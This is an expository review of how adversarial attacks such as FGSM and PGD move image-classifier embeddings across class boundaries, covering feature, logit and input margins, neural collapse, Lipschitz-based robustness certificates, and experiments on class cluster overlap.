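# How adversarial examples affect class separation and margins in learned embeddings

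## Embeddings, class separation and adversarial examples

In a neural network that classifies images, the encoder makes up nearly all of the network and turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. The final layer, a linear classifier, treats these numbers as the coordinates of a point and picks a class based on where the point lies. Training tends to group images of the same class together, so cats end up in one cluster and dogs in another.

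An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network misclassifies it. The classifier receives only the embedding, so the alteration must cause the error by moving the embedding, for example from the cats' region of the space into the dogs'. Researchers have studied how far these embeddings move, whether the clusters of different classes overlap, and whether a different training method can keep the classes separate. They use words like "margin" and "collision" for several different quantities, so these terms need careful definition.

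### A two-dimensional example

Suppose an encoder produces two numbers per image, so each embedding is a point in the plane. Four cat photographs have embeddings (2, 0), (4, 0), (3, 1) and (3, −1). Four dog photographs have the mirror-image embeddings (−2, 0), (−4, 0), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). The class mean, which is the average embedding of a class, is (3, 0) for the cats and (−3, 0) for the dogs.

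The linear classifier has a weight vector w_k and a number b_k, the bias, for each class k. For each class, it gives an embedding z the score w_k·z + b_k, called a logit, and it predicts the class with the highest score. Suppose the cat vector is (1, 0), the dog vector is (−1, 0) and both biases are zero. A point's cat score is then its horizontal coordinate, and its dog score is the negative of that. The two scores are equal along the vertical axis, which is the decision boundary, and everything to the right of it is the cat class region. With more classes, the boundary between any two classes is still flat, so each class region has flat sides.

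Real networks use embeddings with far more than two dimensions, but researchers sometimes reduce them to two to plot them. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) contains such a plot for handwritten digits. For one sample image of each class, a chain of arrows shows how the embedding moves as the attack on that image grows stronger.

### Three margins

How safe is the cat at (2, 0)? The natural answer is its distance from the boundary. For a sample of class i and a rival class j, that distance is

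((w_i − w_j)·z + b_i − b_j) / ||w_i − w_j||

and the feature margin is the smallest such distance over all rivals. The numerator is the difference between the two scores, and the denominator converts it into a length. Here the scores are 2 and −2, the numerator is 4, the vector w_i − w_j is (2, 0) with length 2, and the margin comes out at 2, which is how far the point sits from the vertical axis.

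The logit margin is the gap between the classifier's highest and second-highest scores, in this case 4, and is not a distance. Multiplying both weight vectors by ten raises the logit margin to 40, but the boundary does not move and the feature margin is still 2. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) show in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* that the logit margin is the feature margin times a constant if all the weight vectors are equally far from one another.

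An attacker, however, changes pixels. The input margin is the size of the smallest change to the image that changes the predicted class. Computing it exactly is impractical for deep networks, so researchers run an attack that searches for a nearby boundary point, and the distance to that point is an upper bound on the margin. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023) point out in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* that a large logit margin does not guarantee a large input margin, and they criticise defences that substitute one for the other.

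The encoder's Lipschitz constant connects the two spaces by limiting how far the embedding can move per unit of change in the input. If that limit is 10, the cat with feature margin 2 cannot cross the boundary until its image has changed by at least 0.2. If the limit is 1,000, the same feature margin guarantees only that the image must change by at least 0.002.

### Measuring how far apart classes are

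Margins describe single samples. For whole clusters, some authors report an inter-class margin, the distance or angle between the embeddings of two classes. It ignores how widely each class scatters, but two other measures account for this.

The Fisher ratio divides the squared distance between two class means by the scatter within the classes. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) defines this scatter as the sum of the two within-class variances, each averaged over the dimensions. The cats and the dogs both have variance 0.5 in each direction, so the ratio is 36 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 36. Conventions differ, so numbers from different papers may not be directly comparable. *Characterizing Datasets to Anticipate Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Performance for Radiographic Pneumonia Detection* (2026) sums the variances over dimensions instead of averaging them, and in *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes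 for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) a lower value means better separation.

To compute the silhouette score, let a be a point's average distance to the other members of its class and b its average distance to the nearest other class. The point scores (b − a) / max(a, b), and the silhouette of the data set is the average over all points. For the cat at (2, 0), a is about 1.61 and b about 5.05, so it scores 0.68. Scores lie between −1 and 1, and a score near zero means that the point is about as close to another class as to its own. Neither measure changes when every embedding doubles in size, whereas a feature margin would double.

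### Neural collapse

Networks approach an ideal form of class separation on their training data. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three families of image classifier on seven data sets and continued long after the training error had reached zero. They observed four changes together, which they named neural collapse. The embeddings of each class shrank towards their class mean. The class means, measured from their common centre, approached equal lengths and the widest possible equal angles, an arrangement called a simplex. The classifier's weight vectors lined up with the class means, and the classifier came to choose the class with the nearest mean.

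In a simplex of C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two means is −1/(C − 1). If the C mean vectors are scaled to length one, the squared length of their sum equals C plus the sum of the cosines of all C(C − 1) ordered pairs. This squared length cannot be negative, so the average cosine cannot fall below −1/(C − 1), and the simplex reaches that limit for every pair. The means of two classes point in opposite directions, like the cats and dogs above, while those of three classes are 120 degrees apart and those of ten are only about 96 degrees apart. The weight vectors take the same shape, which satisfies Ngnawé and colleagues' condition and makes the logit margin proportional to the feature margin.

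All of this concerns training images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the collapse does not carry over to test images for a standard network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A simplex in the training embeddings is therefore weak evidence about where the network will place a new image, whether or not the image has been attacked.

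### Attacks and their size limit

An adversarial perturbation is the change δ that an attacker adds to an input x. Researchers limit its size to a number ε, because without a limit an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. They usually measure size with the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the customary limit on CIFAR-10 is 8/255 of the brightness range. The main alternative is the ℓ2 norm, the Euclidean length of the whole change.

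The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image tells, pixel by pixel, whether brightening or darkening would make the network's error worse. FGSM moves every pixel by ε in the harmful direction, all in one step:

x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

where L is the loss, θ the network's weights and y the correct label. Goodfellow and colleagues also explained why such small changes do so much. Take a unit that adds up 784 pixels with weights of average size 0.05. If each pixel moves by 0.1 in the worst direction, the sum moves by 0.1 × 0.05 × 784, or about 3.9. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out. The damage grows with the number of pixels while the limit on each pixel stays put.

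FGSM is fast but does not search for the smallest harmful change. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and projects the image back into the permitted set after each one. An untargeted attack raises the loss for the correct label, and any wrong label counts as success. A targeted attack lowers the loss for a specific wrong label, so the attacker chooses which class region the embedding should enter.

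The value of ε alone is a poor measure of how hard a test is. In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) attacked small undefended digit classifiers in two ways at the same nominal ε. FGSM reduced accuracy by 23.2 points. The other was a one-step attack that rescales the gradient so that only the most sensitive pixel moves by the full ε, and it reduced accuracy by 5.5 points.

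Robust accuracy, the share of test samples still classified correctly under a stated attack, is likewise only as reliable as that attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD 100,000 times from random points around the same images and reached similar losses each time. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed that PGD can still fail to find adversarial examples that exist. If a network's logits are very large, the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to move in even though the decision boundary is no farther away.

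Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one of them with a loss that is unaffected by the scale of the logits. The third searches for the smallest successful change, and the fourth uses no gradients. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded ten per cent.

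### Training against attacks

Adversarial training feeds the network perturbed images, made afresh against its current weights. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average of [ max over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the images it produces. Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained on a mix of clean and FGSM-perturbed images in 2014, cutting a digit classifier's error under that attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on a one-step attack such as FGSM can leave a network open to stronger attacks, so Mądry and colleagues used PGD for the inner maximisation. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) introduced a variant called TRADES, which trains for accuracy on clean images and penalises differences between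 the predictions for an image and its perturbed copy. This penalty pushes the decision boundary away from the data.

### Moving samples and moving regions

An attacker can change the image, and therefore its embedding z, but the network's weights are fixed after training. The vectors w_k, the numbers b_k, the boundary and the means of the clean classes all stay the same. In the example, an attack can move the cat from (2, 0) to (−1, 0), but the boundary is still the vertical axis. Strictly speaking, then, class regions cannot collide when someone attacks a trained network.

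Each training update changes the encoder, which moves the embedding of a given clean image, and the classifier, which shifts or tilts the decision boundary. In adversarial training, the perturbed images also change from step to step. These movements need to be described relative to one another, because embeddings can move without affecting predictions. For example, if the encoder rotated every embedding by 30 degrees and the classifier rotated its weight vectors to match, every class mean would move but no predictions would change.

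Xu and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring in input space, where the images do not move. They defined the speed of the boundary relative to an image as the rate at which that image's input margin grows or shrinks. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, a single update of adversarial training brought the boundary closer to about 29% of the correctly classified images whose margin was already below 8/255. Over longer periods of training, *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that standard training moves the boundary closer to the images on average and that adversarial training considerably weakens this trend. These results show that boundaries move, sometimes closer to the images, but they do not establish the claim by Xie, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *A Deep, Information-theoretic Framework for Robust Biometric Recognition*, that perturbed samples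 make class regions "oscillate" and crash into each other.

### Three meanings of "collision"

The mildest event with this name is a crossing, in which one perturbed sample lands in another class's region, as the cat at (−1, 0) did. Robust accuracy depends only on which side of the boundary each sample lands. As Ismalej and colleagues note, it does not measure how far the embedding moved. A cat that lands just past the axis therefore counts the same as one that lands in the middle of the dogs.

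Two classes overlap if, after the attack perturbs all eight images and we group them by true label, the cats and dogs occupy the same part of the space. Images can cross the decision boundary without the classes overlapping. If the attack moves every cat to the dogs' diamond and every dog to the cats', accuracy falls to zero, but the two groups are as far apart as the clean ones and have the same silhouette score. If the attack instead gathers both groups along the axis, they overlap and the silhouette score drops.

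Published measures do not always distinguish the two. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* defines class overlap as the share of samples closer to the wrong class's mean. Computed with the clean means, that share would be 100% for the swapped diamonds, even though they do not touch. Plots can have a similar problem. *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration* (2025) shows embeddings of thermal images of people and thermal images of background, which separate well when clean and overlap under attack. But in a plot that mixes clean and attacked points, attacked images of people overlapping clean images of background would look much the same as the two attacked groups overlapping each other.

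Embedding collapse is a training failure that can occur without an attacker. The encoder maps every input, whatever its class, to nearly the same point. Lysikova, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Collapse, Not Invariance*, found it in detectors of synthetic speech. In 4 of 24 training runs, the average distance between the embeddings of different recordings was at most 0.17, while in the other 20 it was at least 1.85. Small distances alone don't prove collapse, because an encoder could shrink all its outputs and the classifier could enlarge its weights to compensate. But shrinking leaves the Fisher ratio and the silhouette unchanged, and both were lower in these four runs than in any of the other 20.

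The collapsed runs also had the smallest embedding movement when Lysikova and colleagues disturbed the recordings with noise and filtering. Ranking encoders by how little their embeddings move would therefore have put these runs first. Dividing the movement by the typical distance between samples removes that advantage but does not expose the collapse, because the four collapsed runs looked ordinary by that ratio. Despite its name, neural collapse is nearly the opposite condition, in which each class shrinks to its own mean and the means are as far apart as geometry allows.

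## What can be proved about margins in an embedding

The encoder's Lipschitz constant L turns a feature margin, which is a distance between embeddings, into a guarantee about pixels.

### Margin divided by steepness

Write φ(x) for the embedding of an image x, and let m be its feature margin. By the definition of L, every perturbation δ satisfies

||φ(x + δ) − φ(x)|| ≤ L · ||δ||

If δ is shorter than m/L, this inequality implies that the embedding moves by less than m. The nearest point of the decision boundary is a distance m away, so the embedding stays on the same side and the predicted class does not change. The input margin is therefore at least m/L.

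If an image has a feature margin of 5 and the encoder has Lipschitz constant L = 50, no perturbation shorter than 5/50 = 0.1 can change the image's class. Multiplying every embedding by 10 and moving the classifier's boundaries to match raises the margin to 50, but it also raises L to 500. The guarantee has to stay at 0.1, because the network makes the same predictions as before on every image, attacked or not. A wide feature margin therefore doesn't show that an image is well protected unless we also know L. An image with a margin of only 0.5 has a larger guarantee, 0.5, if its encoder has L = 1.

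The same guarantee can be written with logits. For Euclidean distances, *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives the guaranteed radius as the logit margin divided by √2 · L, where L is now the Lipschitz constant of the whole network, from pixels to logits. The √2 appears because the margin is a gap between two logits, and the gap closes fastest when one falls and the other rises by the same amount. Here too, rescaling the logits leaves the radius unchanged, because the margin and L change by the same factor. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) shows this for temperature scaling, a common remedy for overconfident networks that divides all logits by one number and so changes the confidence scores.

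Brau and colleagues use one CIFAR-10 image and two networks to show how a margin can mislead when L is ignored. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a logit margin of 10.2, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07, an average slope of roughly 146. A network built to have L = 1 had a guaranteed radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

The guarantee is only a lower limit on the radius, and often a loose one. L describes the steepest point anywhere in the input space, which may be far from the image in question. Computing L exactly is intractable for large networks, so researchers usually multiply the layers' constants, which tends to give a value that is far too large. Standard attention layers, the core of transformer networks, have no finite constant because they multiply functions of the input by one another. The guarantee also doesn't ensure correctness, since a misclassified image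 can have a large radius and stays misclassified throughout it.

Some certificates, such as the one for the training method CCAR, cover only changes to the embedding. They guarantee that no displacement shorter than m changes the class, which is the definition of a feature margin. But the attacker changes the pixels, and the encoder determines how far the embedding moves. With m = 5, a pixel change of length 0.2 is harmless if the encoder's Lipschitz constant L is 20, since the embedding moves by at most 4. If L is 50, it could move by 10. Feature margins and input margins may still rank images in the same order in practice, which Ngnawé and colleagues call margin consistency, but this has to be measured. Theorems on the margins that optimisers reach are relevant to robustness only to the extent that they also limit L.

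### The ceiling on a sphere

Many networks divide each embedding by its length, which puts all embeddings on a sphere of radius one. Multiplying the embeddings by 10 then has no effect, because the division undoes it. The sphere also limits how far apart the classes can be.

Two vectors of length one at an angle θ are √(2 − 2cos θ) apart. If C class means of length one form a regular simplex, the cosine of the angle between any two is −1/(C − 1), so they are √(2C/(C − 1)) apart. The distance is 2 for two classes, 1.49 for 10 and 1.42 for 100, and it approaches √2 (about 1.41) as C grows. Papyan and colleagues proved that no arrangement of C vectors of length at most one has a larger minimum distance between any two vectors.

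The boundary between two classes in a simplex runs halfway between their means. With 10 classes, an embedding exactly at its class mean has a feature margin of 0.745, the largest of any point on the sphere, so the guaranteed radius is at most 0.745/L. Guaranteeing a radius of 0.5 requires an encoder with L below about 1.5. Once the means form a simplex, any further gain must come from a smaller L. L must also account for dividing the embedding by its length, which magnifies small movements when the original embedding is short.

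L cannot be arbitrarily small either. Suppose two images of different classes are a distance D apart and the encoder sends them to class means 1.49 apart. Then L is at least 1.49/D, and the guaranteed radius is at most D/2. No classifier can guarantee a larger radius for both images, because the regions around them would overlap.

A simplex of C classes also needs at least C − 1 dimensions, so an encoder with 512 dimensions has room for at most 513 classes. *POUR* (2025) shows that, with enough room, the simplex is the only arrangement that maximises the smallest angle between class means. With more classes, there is no general formula for the best arrangement, and *Learning Towards the Largest Margins* (2022) notes that explicit solutions are known for only a handful of cases. In two dimensions, for example, the best arrangement spaces the class means evenly around the unit circle, which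 puts neighbours 0.62 apart for ten classes and 0.06 apart for a hundred.

### A bound from the encoder's local steepness

One way to improve on m/L is to measure the encoder's steepness near the image instead of everywhere. Yang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Spectral regularization for adversarially-robust representation learning*, do this with the Jacobian J(x), the matrix of derivatives of each embedding coordinate with respect to each pixel. Its norm ||J(x)||, the largest singular value, is the factor by which the encoder stretches a tiny change at x in the worst direction. Consider only perturbations of length at most R. Any of them that changes the class must have length at least

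m / max ||J(y)||

where the maximum runs over all inputs y within R of x.

This holds because the gap between the logits of the correct class c and the new class k must shrink to zero along the straight line from the clean image to the attacked one. The gap can shrink by at most ||w_c − w_k|| · ||J|| per unit of distance, so the perturbation must be at least as long as the initial gap divided by this rate. The initial gap divided by ||w_c − w_k|| is the distance to the boundary between c and k, which is at least m, so the perturbation's length is at least m / ||J||.

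Both the numerator and the denominator depend on the encoder, but only the numerator also depends on the classifier. A group that trains an encoder for other people to use with their own classifiers can therefore limit the steepness without knowing what the classes will be.

Yang and colleagues turned the bound into a regulariser, an extra term that training tries to keep small. Searching all the inputs around each image for the largest Jacobian would take too long, so they started from the Jacobian at the image itself. They then replaced its norm with an upper limit, the product of the largest singular values of the encoder's weight matrices, and finally replaced the product with a sum:

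(γ/2) · Σ σ_max(W_l)²

The sum runs over every layer l except the final classifier, and γ sets the strength of the penalty.

Rescaling can lower the penalty without changing m/L, by making the embeddings smaller and the classifier's weights larger. Something like this happened in the smallest experiment, in which a network with eight hidden units learned the XOR function on four points. The encoder's weights shrank and the classifier's grew. But the decision boundary also moved away from the data, so rescaling cannot explain the whole effect. An older penalty that included the classifier mostly shrank the classifier's weights and barely moved the boundary.

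For larger networks, Yang and colleagues estimated input margins with an attack that searches for the nearest boundary point, so these margins are measured rather than proved. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained with either penalty was more accurate and more robust than one trained with neither, and the two penalties performed about equally well. Most of the gain came from images that had been closest to the boundary. The new penalty helped more in transfer learning, where they trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and then adapted it to CIFAR-10. Using the penalty in the first stage substantially increased distances to the boundary, with accuracy close to 96% either way, but using it in the second stage usually reduced them. The new penalty only slightly improved encoders trained without labels.

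### Forcing a chosen wrong class

The bounds so far concern the nearest boundary. A targeted attack must reach one particular class region, which might be much farther away. In a simplex, all the other classes are equally far away in the embedding, but this does not determine their distances in pixels.

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, proved that under certain assumptions, the extra change to an image needed to choose which wrong class it is assigned becomes negligible as images get larger. They treat an image with n pixel values as a point in the n-dimensional unit cube. For any set that fills half of the cube, the share of the cube farther than ε from the set is at most e^(−πε²), whatever n is. At ε = 2 this share is below four millionths, while the diagonal of the cube for a 400 × 400 colour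 image is almost 700 long, so nearly every point is close to every large region.

A target region usually fills less than half of the cube. If it fills a share V, widening it by √(ln(1/V)/π) is enough to bring it up to half, and the argument continues from there. For V = 0.1 this extra distance is 0.86, and it does not grow with n. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measure perturbations by the mean squared change per pixel value, γ. If γ is fixed, the total length √(nγ) grows with n, so the extra distance becomes a smaller fraction of it. By their formula, when V = 0.1 and γ = 0.0001, the mean squared change that suffices for a targeted attack is 6.5 times the untargeted figure for 64 × 64 colour images and 1.6 times for 400 × 400.

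The theorem assumes that every class region fills at least some fixed share of the cube, however large n becomes. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because the average share is one divided by the number of classes, but a single region could still be tiny. The theorem also needs a limit on how densely the images of a class can be packed. When the researchers fitted a box around each class, its volume was e^(−λn), where λ averaged 0.80 for photographs of vegetable seeds at 32 × 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 × 96. These estimates are rough because most of the images were altered copies of a few hundred originals. Still, they imply densities so high that the theorem's lower limit on the chance of a successful attack falls below zero, so the theorem does not establish whether attacks on real images are likely to succeed.

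They trained 192 networks on three data sets at four resolutions, with four architectures, each undefended or with one of three defences. For the most robust network at each resolution, they found the mean squared change at which 90% of attacks succeeded. The table gives the ratio of this figure for targeted attacks, averaged over target classes, to the figure for untargeted attacks.

| Data set | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 | 256 × 256 | 400 × 400 |
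|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds (15 classes) | 3.82 | 3.32 | 2.17 | 2.25 |
| Food (30 classes) | 3.56 | 3.17 | 2.92 | 2.63 |
| AI-generated images, by generator (10 classes) | 3.46 | 2.27 | 2.52 | 3.90 |

The ratio fell overall for seeds and food but not for the AI-generated images, where Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suspect numerical noise because the perturbations were so small. For the hardest target class at 400 × 400, the ratios were 3.15, 4.41 and 6.48, which is not negligible. Taking square roots converts the ratios to distances, which makes the differences look smaller. By that measure, the average targeted perturbation at this resolution was between 1.5 and 2 times as long as the untargeted one. Perturbations could move images between every pair of classes, even those placed far apart in the embedding.

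They also report that attacks of both kinds become easier at higher resolution, which is true per pixel. For the seeds, the mean squared change in untargeted attacks fell from 0.00067 at 64 × 64 to 0.00004 at 400 × 400. But the number of pixel values rose 39-fold, so the perturbation's Euclidean length, the distance used in m/L, grew from about 2.9 to 4.6. It grew for the other two data sets as well, so by this measure the networks for larger images were harder to attack.

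### Networks with a limited Lipschitz constant

Some researchers build networks with a known bound on L instead of estimating L after training. If no layer magnifies a change in its input, L is at most 1 for the whole network. A linear layer meets this condition when the largest singular value of its weight matrix is at most 1. A layer that shrinks everything also meets it but shrinks the margins too, so designers prefer orthogonal matrices, which preserve all lengths.

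Brau and colleagues describe several ways to obtain orthogonal weight matrices. A penalty during training can push the weights towards orthogonality but does not guarantee it. A formula such as exp(θ − θᵀ) turns any square matrix θ into an orthogonal one, so training can adjust θ freely. The optimiser can also be restricted to moving from one orthogonal matrix to another. With L fixed, a larger logit margin guarantees robustness within a larger radius, and training can enlarge the margin directly, for example by penalising every image whose logit margin is below √2 · L · ε for a desired radius ε.

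Chiron and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with different limits on L. Certified accuracy in the table is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and whose guaranteed radius is at least 36/255, or about 0.14. AutoAttack accuracy allows perturbations of Euclidean length up to 0.5.

| Limit on L | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
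| 1 | 63.1% | 47.5% | 55.9% |
| 4 | 78.2% | 51.8% | 62.1% |
| 16 | 85.5% | 46.1% | 47.2% |
| 32 | 86.7% | 41.9% | 30.8% |
| 128 | 88.6% | 32.8% | 0.8% |

The limit matters because of its effect on training. Multiplying the logits by four turns a network with L = 1 into one with L = 4 without changing any prediction. But the usual loss falls as logit margins grow, and a network trained with a high limit can produce large logit margins while its boundaries stay close to the images. The last row also shows that the guarantee can be loose. Almost no image had a certified radius of 0.14, yet a third of the images withstood AutoAttack at 0.5. An ordinary network reached 93.0% on clean images and 0.3% under the same attack. Adversarial training with PGD reached 87.0% on clean images and 61.9% under attack. The latter is higher than in any row of the table, but the method offers no guarantee.

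The best certified results come from larger networks. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained networks of up to two billion parameters with an optimiser that keeps the weights orthogonal. They replaced convolutions, the usual way of combining neighbouring pixels, with shifts, which preserve lengths exactly. On CIFAR-10 they certified 73.2% of test images at radius 36/255, against 70.6% for BRONet, a network from 2025. Adding AI-generated training images raised this to 79.2%. A network twice as large, also trained with generated images, reached 81.7%, with 92.7% accuracy on clean images. At radius 108/255, its certified share fell to 55.8%. On ImageNet they certified 41.2% at radius 36/255 and, with a separately trained network, 22.4% at radius 1.

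These radii are small. A change of length 36/255, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, alters each value by about two-thirds of one brightness level out of 255. The usual ℓ∞ limit allows eight levels per value, so a perturbation within that limit can be twelve times as long. Brau and colleagues cite an estimate that doubling the training set adds only about 5% to certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. They know of no transformer with certificates at comparable radii.

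The main alternative is randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. It works with any network, including transformers, and the noise limits how steeply the vote can change as the image changes. But each prediction takes many runs of the network, and the guarantee holds only with high probability.

Even a correct theorem can produce a false certificate when a computer evaluates it. A common method for finding a matrix's largest singular value approaches the answer from below, so stopping it early understates L and overstates the radius. Rounding also causes errors. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found counterexamples to certificates from a formally verified program. The program did its own arithmetic exactly, but the network it certified rounded its numbers. Someone who controls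 the weights can exploit this to obtain false certificates for ordinary test images. Murray proposes keeping the L of the network in exact arithmetic and separately bounding how far rounding can shift the real network's outputs.

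## What attacks do to class clusters in trained networks

Neural collapse leaves the training images of each class in a tight cluster, with the clusters as far apart as geometry allows. Papyan and colleagues expected this arrangement to help against adversarial examples. Su, Zhang and colleagues attacked collapsed networks and measured how the clusters changed in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (2023, revised 2024).

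### How Su and colleagues ran the test

The experiments used two convolutional networks, a ResNet18 and a VGG11, trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Training lasted 400 epochs, or passes through the data, long enough for the training error to reach zero and the clusters to tighten. Each run was repeated three times. The attack was PGD with ten steps and the usual limit of 8/255. Most of the measurements used training images, where the collapse is strongest and class separation is therefore most likely to survive the attack.

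The control was Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/255, added to each pixel value. PGD can't change any value by more than 8/255, so the noise is typically at least as large as the attack in Euclidean length. If PGD does more damage, its direction must be responsible.

To measure the tightness of the clusters, Su and colleagues used

Tr(Σ_B† Σ_W)

where Σ_W is the covariance of embeddings around their own class mean, Σ_B is the covariance of the class means around their common centre, and † marks an inverse that ignores directions in which the means don't differ. It works roughly like a Fisher ratio turned upside down, so it approaches zero as the classes collapse. For the four cats and four dogs in the two-dimensional example, it equals 0.5/9, or about 0.056. Like the silhouette score, it would stay the same if an attack swapped the two groups. Separate measures track whether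 the class means have equal lengths and equal angles.

### Where the attacked images land

Noise barely changed the simplex. Su and colleagues left the curves for noisy images out of their plots because they were so close to those for clean images. PGD reduced accuracy to zero, and the attacked images, grouped by true label, formed neither tight clusters nor a simplex. Weaker attacks, at 2/255 and 4/255, also disrupted the clusters and the simplex, but less severely.

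Su and colleagues then grouped the attacked images by predicted label, so every image the network now called a dog went into the dog group. The average embedding of each group pointed in nearly the same direction as the mean of the clean images in that class. They compare the deviations with 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees, whereas the clean means of two CIFAR-10 classes are 96 degrees apart. The lengths of the averages were uneven, however. They call this movement into another class's cluster "cluster leaping", and they also found it on CIFAR-100. The result isn't obvious, because an untargeted attack only pushes an image away from its true class and could have left it in empty space between the clusters.

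Averages can exaggerate the leap, though. In a simplex of ten classes, the centred means add up to zero, so the average of the nine other means is −1/9 times the dog mean. Suppose an attack brought equal numbers of images from those nine classes exactly halfway to the dogs. The average of all these images would be

½ · (1 − 1/9) = 4/9

of the dog mean, in exactly the right direction. Yet every single image would still be 48 degrees away from it.

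Targeted attacks avoid this problem. Su and colleagues moved images of each class towards the next, and those of the last class towards the first, and every attack succeeded. The images moved to each target all came from a single class, so sideways deviations towards different classes could not cancel. The averages of these images lined up closely with the target means, and the angles between them were nearly equal, as in a simplex. If the images had stopped halfway, their average would have been 48 degrees from the target mean, so the typical image must have gone well past the boundary.

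On average, the attacked points lay in almost exactly the same direction as the mean of the target class. On CIFAR-10, however, the two averages differed in length, and the attacked images scattered more widely around their average than clean images do. Su and colleagues therefore overstate the match when they write in their introduction that the attacked points land almost exactly on the target class mean.

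### Which wrong class an attack reaches

Rozenberg, Elidan and El-Yaniv (2019), in *MADNET*, found that an untargeted attack, which can end in any wrong class, often ends in an adjacent one. They trained a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, measured the distances between class means, and attacked the network with the Carlini–Wagner method, which searches for a small change that alters the label. The network often classified attacked images of trucks as automobiles, the class with the nearest mean, and attacked images of dogs as cats. They caution that these distances give only partial information about where an attack will end.

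In the networks that Su and colleagues studied, the mean embeddings of each class's clean images were almost equally far apart, so no class had an obvious neighbour. Untargeted attacks still produced some labels more often than others. The likely reason is that the encoder can make one region easier to reach by changing pixels than another at the same distance in the embedding.

Neighbouring classes matter more when the embedding has too few dimensions for a simplex. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) studies vision transformers whose embeddings pass through a narrow layer of m numbers. An attack that changed the prediction from truck to car also lowered the score for horse and raised the score for ship. With m = 2, the arrangement of the class vectors predicted such score changes with a correlation of up to 0.89. With m = 10, which is enough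 for a simplex of ten classes, the correlation fell to 0.16. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 at m = 20 to 0.34 at m = 100.

Rozenberg and colleagues' defence, MadNet, pulls each class together and pushes different classes apart during training. It also penalises the encoder's Jacobian, so it acts on both the margin and the steepness of the encoder. Under ten-step PGD, a weak test, with a limit of 0.02 (about 5/255), MadNet still correctly classified 55.2% of the CIFAR-10 test images it had classified correctly before the attack, compared with none for an ordinary network.

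### Do the classes collide?

In an ordinary network with fixed weights, attacks easily push images across class boundaries. PGD moved every training image that Su and colleagues attacked into a wrong class region. Whether the classes also overlap depends on where the attack moves the images.

The circular attack moved all the images of each CIFAR-10 class into the next class's region, so the classes crossed without overlapping. Accuracy was zero, but the ten attacked classes still occupied ten different regions, as in the example where the cats and dogs trade places. If an attacker instead aimed every image at the dog region, all ten classes would overlap there. Su and colleagues didn't test this, but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that perturbations could move images between every pair of classes in their data sets.

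Untargeted attacks do cause some overlap between classes. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so if an attack produces uneven numbers of predicted labels, some label must have more than 5,000 images, drawn from at least two true classes. Those classes then share that label's region. The loss of tight clusters by true label is consistent with this. But neither result shows how much the classes mix, because they could still occupy separate parts of the region.

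Shor, Fetaya and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers*, plotted embeddings before and after an attack. Their baseline encoder was a small convolutional network trained to compress and reconstruct handwritten digits from the MNIST data set. They froze it, trained a classifier on its embeddings and attacked the pair for 100 steps. The digits formed separate clusters in the clean embeddings but were intermixed after the attack. The plots use t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional points in a plane and tries to keep near neighbours together. It doesn't preserve distances between clusters, so the plots are evidence of overlap but not of how far the embeddings moved. The encoder also wasn't trained to separate classes, so its clusters may have been easier to mix than those of a collapsed classifier.

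### A classifier whose clusters seemed to survive

Shor and colleagues mainly studied a different kind of classifier. For each image, the system fits a small neural network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its brightness. Most of this network's weights are the same for all images, and a vector of 512 numbers holds what is particular to one image. The classifier receives this vector instead of the pixels, so the vector serves as the embedding. To change it, an attacker has to alter the image and wait for the system to repeat the fitting.

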